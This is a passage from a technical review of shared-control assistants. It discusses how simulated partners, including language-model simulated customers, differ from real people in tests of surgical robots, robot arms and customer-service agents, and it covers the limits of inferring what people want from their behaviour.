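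This works well for games that move one square at a time. But the browser needs a new set of pictures after every step, so a round trip of 100 milliseconds would limit the game to about ten steps a second, whereas Lunar Lander runs at 50. Carvalho and colleagues also say the method may be impractical with many possible actions or continuous ones, which would rule out most joysticks. The software supports at most two agents.

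The best demonstration of Carvalho and colleagues' software for human–agent teams is the *Overcooked* study by Jha and colleagues, in which people rated the cross-environment agent above one that scored higher. Carvalho and colleagues could ask for ratings straight after each stage of play and check the stored games for collisions, which helped to explain the result. They also ran a trial in which 30 people could ask one of three language models for help with a task they had not been told about. The trial had ten people per model and used older models chosen for their low price, so it shows that the software works but provides little evidence about the models.

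*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents two tools. CoGrid, a library for building grid games, ran 1,024 copies of *Overcooked* on a graphics processor at a combined 5.6 million steps a second. A slower version of the same code can run in a browser. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns simulators, including those not made with CoGrid, into online experiments with any number of people and agents.

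The whole simulator can run in each participant's browser, so their key presses take effect at once. When another person's input is late, the browser predicts that this person is repeating their last action, much like the slow Lunar Lander pilot. If the prediction is wrong, the browser returns to the last confirmed state and replays the steps with the correct input. This requires a simulator that always produces the same result from the same random seed and can save and restore its state.

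McDonald and Gonzalez tested the tools with *Overcooked* and a simple volleyball game. In *Overcooked*, they analysed 23 people who played with an agent and 18 pairs of people, over 20 episodes each. The human pairs improved steadily, while the teams with an agent showed no significant change. But within those teams, people gradually delivered more of the dishes themselves, which the team's score alone would not have shown.

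All of these experiments ran the simulator on the server, so they did not test the method for hiding delays. The researchers recruited separately for the two kinds of team, which makes differences between them harder to interpret. They also excluded participants who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who had walked away from a cooking game, but in a shared-control study it could also remove people who had let go of the controls because the assistant was flying well or ignoring their input.

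The team games used to demonstrate these packages gave each player a separate body. To adapt the Multi-User Gymnasium to shared control, a designer could write a simulator that accepts two inputs, applies the combination rule and moves one craft. The software would then run it as an ordinary two-player game. This would be enough for a keyboard task such as Lunar Lander, but a person using a browser can't feel the assistant push back, so tests of a shared instrument still need a laboratory.

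## Where simulated partners differ from people

A designer can replace the simulated partner with a person to test whether an assistant that worked well in simulation still works well. Zhang and colleagues did this with their surgical robot. They had trained it with two kinds of partner, so their study also offers some evidence on which kind better prepares a robot to work with people.

### A surgical robot and two operators

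The study models the task as a Markov game between a human side and a robot side that share a team reward, the average of their individual rewards. At every step, both sides observe the same six numbers: the instrument's velocity in three directions, its distance from the planned straight path, its distance from an obstacle, and its progress towards the goal. Neither side has a hidden goal, so the difficulty is coordinating their forces. The robot doesn't observe its partner's force and can only infer it from how the instrument moves.

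In the main task, a ball with a radius of 5 centimetres blocks the path. An attempt succeeds if the instrument comes within 1 centimetre of the goal in 1,200 steps (20 seconds). Hitting the ball lowers the reward but doesn't end the attempt.

One set of robots trained with the fixed spring-and-damper partner, and another with a neural network that learned alongside them. Each set used three algorithms. MADDPG and rMAPPO both have central critics and subtract points for getting too close to the obstacle. MADDPG reuses stored experience, while rMAPPO is a version of MAPPO with a memory of recent steps. The third, the *epigraph* method, keeps safety separate from the task reward. It looks for the smallest number $z$ that satisfies

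$$\max\{J_{\text{safety}},\; J_{\text{perf}} - z\} \le 0.$$

$J_{\text{perf}}$ is the expected penalty for doing the task badly. $J_{\text{safety}}$ estimates the worst value that a safety signal will reach. The signal is −0.5 when the instrument is 8 millimetres from the obstacle and at least 0.5 when it is within half a millimetre. Both quantities must be zero or less, so a faster route cannot make up for a collision.

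In simulation, the co-trained pairs covered 88% to 97% of the distance to the goal but ran out of time. With the fixed partner, rMAPPO took 897 steps on average and the epigraph method took 1,025. MADDPG also ran out of time with that partner. None of these pairs hit the ball.

The researchers then froze one robot from each combination, and two operators each made five attempts with every robot. A negative force cosine means that the operator and the robot mostly pushed against each other.

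| Algorithm | Training partner | Successes | Average steps | Time overlapping the ball | Force cosine | Effort cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 1.9% | −0.06 | 31% |
| MADDPG | Co-trained | 9 of 10 | 787 | 0% | −0.74 | 74% |
| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 2.1% | −0.32 | 42% |
| rMAPPO | Co-trained | 7 of 10 | 899 | 0.4% | −0.95 | 86% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 0% | 0.31 | 18% |
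| Epigraph | Co-trained | 10 of 10 | 668 | 0% | −0.66 | 54% |

The fixed-partner robots succeeded in all 30 attempts and the co-trained robots in 26 of 30. Even if all 60 attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine ($p = 0.11$). The difference in opposition is much larger and appears with all three algorithms. But each row describes a single trained robot, and another training run might have produced one that behaved differently. If the partner made no difference, all three differences would still be in the same direction one time in four.

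Simulation predicted both speed and safety poorly. All six robots finished sooner with the operators than the simulated pairs had on average, but three of them now hit the ball. Two of those three were fixed-partner robots, which still had perfect success rates because success only required reaching the goal. The epigraph robots avoided the ball with both operators. The epigraph method had also been the most dependable in simulation when the researchers replaced the ball with a cube without retraining the co-trained pairs. The epigraph pair covered 93% of the distance without touching the cube, whereas the rMAPPO pair overlapped it 1.1% of the time and the MADDPG pair covered only 60% of the distance.

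The comparison between training partners has a more serious weakness than its size. The operators moved a stylus, and the software turned its movement into a force:

$$F^h = K_H\,(p^{\text{dev}} - p) + D_H\,(v^{\text{dev}} - v).$$

Here $p^{\text{dev}}$ and $v^{\text{dev}}$ are the position and velocity of the stylus, and $p$ and $v$ are those of the instrument. The fixed training partner follows the same law, except that its spring pulls towards a point on the straight path instead of towards a stylus. In the trials, the spring was 2.8 times as stiff as in training and the damper 4.3 times as strong. The fixed-partner robots had therefore already trained with this kind of force, while the co-trained robots had trained only with a network that could push in any direction. Some of the fixed partner's advantage may come from its resemblance to the interface rather than to people.

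The interface also limited what operators could express. The spring alone reaches the force limit when the stylus is 2.4 centimetres from the instrument in one direction. With the co-trained MADDPG robot, the typical gap was 8 centimetres, so operators must often have been pushing at the limit, where moving the stylus further made no difference.

The co-trained robots also performed worse in simulation, before any person was involved, so they may have needed more training. A designer could separate these explanations by pairing the co-trained robots with the spring and damper, and the fixed-partner robots with the co-trained networks. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, and they treat their results as evidence of whether the robots are compatible with people.

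### Simulated customers and real ones

Language models often play the customer in tests of artificial customer-service agents, but *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons with people were still scarce. In the largest recent comparison of simulated and real users, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 language models in that role. The same agent served the people and the models.

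The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave all the details at once, stayed polite, and quietly tried another approach when the agent made a mistake. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o.

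By contrast, the agent did worse with four models that researchers had specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. A low score with a simulated partner therefore doesn't show that the partner is realistic either. The Lunar Lander clones that could hardly fly also showed this.

The researchers scored how closely each model, acting as a user, resembled people on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers described the differences to one model and asked it to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Many of the models in the study are no longer current, but newer ones are not necessarily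 more realistic. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check were successful, so even the measure of success was in doubt. A programmed definition of success could cause the same problem in shared control. For instance, a pilot who changes her mind and lands safely beside the flags could be counted as having failed.

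These results apply most directly to assistants that propose actions and wait for approval, because the customers took turns with the agent and did not steer anything. The people were also playing a role. But the researchers' advice is useful for shared control too. They recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, repeating a varied sample of the tests with people, and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

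### People respond to the assistant

A simulated partner that ignores the assistance will keep pursuing its original goal, but a person may change goals. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a robot arm that helps a person clear bottles from a table. The robot has information that one bottle is the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy, and can move towards the better one to suggest a change of plan.

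In their model, the person infers the robot's goal from its last few movements. If that goal differs from hers, she adopts it with probability $\alpha$ at each step and otherwise keeps her own. The robot isn't given $\alpha$, which the researchers call her *adaptability*, so it estimates both $\alpha$ and her current goal from her commands. Since only the robot's actions move the arm, a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore her. The reward therefore includes a penalty for every step on which the two disagree.

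As an invented example, suppose the better bottle is worth 20 points and hers 10, reaching either takes eight steps, and each step of disagreement loses 2 points. If $\alpha = 0$, insisting on the better bottle earns $20 - 16 = 4$, less than the 10 from giving way, so the robot should give way. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and she recognises the robot's goal at once, they disagree for about two steps on average. Insisting then earns about 16, so the robot should try to persuade her. The two options earn the same when $\alpha$ is about 0.14.

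In an experiment with 51 people, this approach significantly improved the team's performance compared with a robot that always followed the person's preference, and trust in the robot remained high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that many users adapted to the robot. It also describes a robot that never gives way. That robot always reaches the best goal, but people trust it less.

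A designer can use the same model to make a simulated partner more realistic, by giving it a different $\alpha$ in each training episode. But the model covers only switching between known goals, and it assumes that the robot is right about which goal is better. If the feeding robot that misjudged the position of the food had used this model, it would have tried to get people to accept its mistake.

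If the assistant also keeps learning while people use it, the assistant and its users adapt to each other. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports three experiments in which people's behaviour settled into the equilibria that game theory describes. This gives some reason to hope that people's adaptation is predictable. But the assistant and its user may settle into one equilibrium when another would be better for both.

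### Skill differs between people and changes with practice

People can improve within one session. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand that a person and a program control together, average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. A simulated partner that matched the participants' first attempts would no longer match them by the third.

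The corridor shows when such a difference matters. With a step cost of $c$, an assistant that passes every press through has an expected return of

$$\frac{p^2 - 2c}{p^2 + (1-p)^2},$$

and one that takes over after the first press has $p - 2c$. At $c = 0.1$, passing presses through is better for a partner whose presses are right 80% of the time (0.647 against 0.600). For a person who is right only 60% of the time, taking over is better (0.400 against 0.308). An assistant that trained with the 80% partner would therefore make the wrong choice for her and lose 0.092 per episode.

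The comparison simplifies to a rule: pass the presses through if

$$p > 0.5 + 2c.$$

At this step cost, the threshold is 70%. If the simulated partner is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, the assistant still makes the right decision, because both figures are above the threshold. A smaller error can lead to the wrong decision if the two figures fall on either side of the threshold, as when the partner is right 72% of the time and the person 68%, although the loss is then only about 0.015. A designer should therefore look for errors in the partner that would change what the assistant does, not only for the largest errors.

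Training with an average partner doesn't solve the problem when people differ. If half the users are right 80% of the time and half 60%, the average is 70%, where taking over and passing presses through are equally good policies. Taking over for everyone would earn 0.50 on average, passing everyone's presses through 0.48, and choosing the better policy for each person 0.52.

To do that, the assistant has to estimate $p$. It can't observe the goal, but it can count how often the first two presses in an episode agree, which is 68% of the time when $p = 0.8$ and 52% when $p = 0.6$. Distinguishing the two rates with the usual 80% power takes about 70 pairs of presses, or some 40 to 50 episodes if the assistant counts every successive pair. An assistant that takes over after the first press never observes a second, so it can't learn that a person has become more reliable unless someone tells it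 whether it reached the right end.

A more general remedy is to prepare several models of the person and keep estimating which ones fit. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) builds these models in levels. The simplest simulated person plans as if the robot were not there. The first robot plans its best response to her, the next person plans her best response to that robot, and so on.

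During the task, the robot compares the system's actual movement with what each model of the person predicted. Models with smaller errors receive higher probabilities, and older errors count for less. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 (an invented value), an error from ten steps ago has 35% of the weight of a new one, so the probabilities can adjust when the person's behaviour changes. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the models.

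In simulation, the estimated probabilities moved closer to the true ones, and the robot's total cost was lower than when it assumed the most likely model or averaged the responses it had prepared for each model. This was a favourable test, because the simulated person's behaviour was a mixture of the same candidate models. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues state that the method cannot identify behaviour outside that set. The approximations they use to simplify the calculation also mean that the robot needs only the average of the commands it expects. That could be dangerous if the person might steer either hard left or hard right around an obstacle, because the average of those commands is straight ahead.

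### Delay and memory

The spring-and-damper partner responds to the instrument's position 60 times a second with no delay. The perception and movement delays that Simmons and colleagues took from measurements of people total 140 to 190 milliseconds. At the partner's intended speed of 2 centimetres per second, the instrument moves 3 to 4 millimetres in that time, about half the width of the 7.5-millimetre zone around the obstacle that counts as dangerous in the surgical study. Zhang and colleagues list sensitivity to delay as future work.

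The usual slow or laggy simulated pilots don't reproduce this, because they base each new action on the current situation. In *To the Noise and Back*, the assistant raised such a pilot's rate of reaching the correct goal in a block-pushing task from 42% to 74%. This shows that the assistant can interrupt a movement that has gone on too long, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant could help someone who is correcting for a position the block has already left.

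A simulated partner may also perceive the task differently from a person. *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents without people and then paired them with a person. The agents received images 128 pixels wide, while the person saw images 1,024 pixels wide.

Delays are easier to correct than most other differences, because designers can measure them without knowing what the person wants. They can then build these delays into the simulated partner, as Simmons and colleagues did, and give the assistant a memory of recent commands.

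### People want control as well as success

A simulated partner usually keeps issuing commands however little effect they have, but people notice when a robot stops following their commands. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to steer a robot arm towards a small can. The system blended the person's command with the assistant's to set the arm's direction, giving the assistant a weight $\alpha$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The joystick set the speed, so the arm moved only when the person moved the joystick.

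Higher weights gave shorter paths, but people felt less in control of the movement they saw. Across all trials, longer paths went with a stronger sense of control ($r = 0.52$). The weight affected both, so this correlation doesn't mean that efficiency itself reduces the sense of control. Some trials with high weights had a nearly ideal path and a sense of control above the midpoint of the scale.

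A possible explanation is that people mind being contradicted more than being helped. Collier and colleagues propose measuring this with the angle between the person's command $a^h$ and the executed command $u$:

$$\theta_d = \operatorname{arctan2}\bigl(|u \times a^h|,\; u \cdot a^h\bigr).$$

If the person and the robot want to move at right angles to each other at the same speed, giving the robot a weight of 0.25 turns the person's command by 18 degrees, and a weight of 0.75 turns it by 72. If they want to move in the same direction, the angle is 0 whatever the weight. In the study, people tended to feel less in control when the angle was larger. A designer could therefore penalize the angle in the reward, though the researchers have not tested whether this would preserve people's sense of control.

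People could also set the weight themselves with a dial. In about half of 192 trials, the average weight was close to 0.5, the starting position, so people may have left it there. In two thirds of the trials, they never touched the dial during the task. A dial may work as a personal setting, but people seem unlikely to adjust it from moment to moment.

Assistance doesn't always weaken the sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of robots that people operate with both hands, the group without assistance rated its overall control at 5.8. One group with assistance rated it at 6.5, and another, whose assistant adapted to their emotional state, rated it at 7.4. Operating two arms is harder than reaching for a can, so help may have let people do what they intended. But the assisted groups reported more mental and physical effort during the first task, which suggests that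 they needed time to get used to the assistant.

Unwanted help can also slow people down, and simulated partners may not reproduce this delay. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) compared methods for helping people drive a robot with a keyboard. One method produced shorter paths but took longer and required more key presses. It often forced people onto a route they had not intended, and they called it "too present" and "too aggressive". A simulated partner that never stops to work out what the robot is doing would probably benefit from the shorter path without the delay. Some participants said they might have preferred this method after more practice, so results from a single session are not conclusive.

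### What a person wants and how she errs

Better recordings would reduce most of these differences. They cannot remove one further problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $\mathcal{H}$, which is how she turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Her policy is then

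$$\pi_h = \mathcal{H}(R).$$

An observer sees only a person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so even perfect knowledge of the policy rules out no reward function.

Suppose a person in the corridor presses right 80% of the time. She may want the right-hand end and err 20% of the time, want the left-hand end and err 80% of the time, or have no goal and press right that often anyway. The presses are equally likely in each case, so an assistant cannot tell which is true, however many presses it observes. The method above for estimating $p$ likewise cannot distinguish $p = 0.8$ from $p = 0.2$, because successive presses agree 68% of the time in both cases.

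Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to separate her goals from her errors. If a description of her goals and errors fits her behaviour, the description with both reversed fits equally well and is only a few symbols longer. Descriptions in which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are among the shortest possible. They conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true description is probably longer, because it has to record exactly how strong each of her biases is.

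They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An observer cannot get these from behaviour alone. In the corridor, it is enough to assume that people press towards their goal more often than away from it. Such assumptions are often available in shared control because the possible goals are few and familiar. The user can also press a button to report success after each attempt, as in Reddy and colleagues' method, but the assistant must then assume that she presses it when she is satisfied.

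*Human irrationality* (2021) inferred a simulated person's rewards using either the correct model of her irrationality or a model that always assumed a Boltzmann chooser. Always assuming a Boltzmann chooser reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice implies that the distant reward can't be much larger.

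Errors about what the person was able to do are also harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that in the most extreme case they lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In the feeding task, a robot that didn't know the joystick controls only two directions at a time might conclude that a user who never tilts the fork wants it level. The paper also found that some of these errors are much less harmful than others, so a designer who can't avoid them may be able to choose the safer kind.

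The best answer to the pessimistic reading is in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022). Hong and Bhatia confirm that a small, specially constructed bias can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward's error. Improving models of people is then worthwhile even if they never become perfect.

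A designer still has to check the assumptions with people whose goals she knows, for example by telling each participant where to land. Simulated partners can't provide this check, because the designer chose both their goals and their mistakes.
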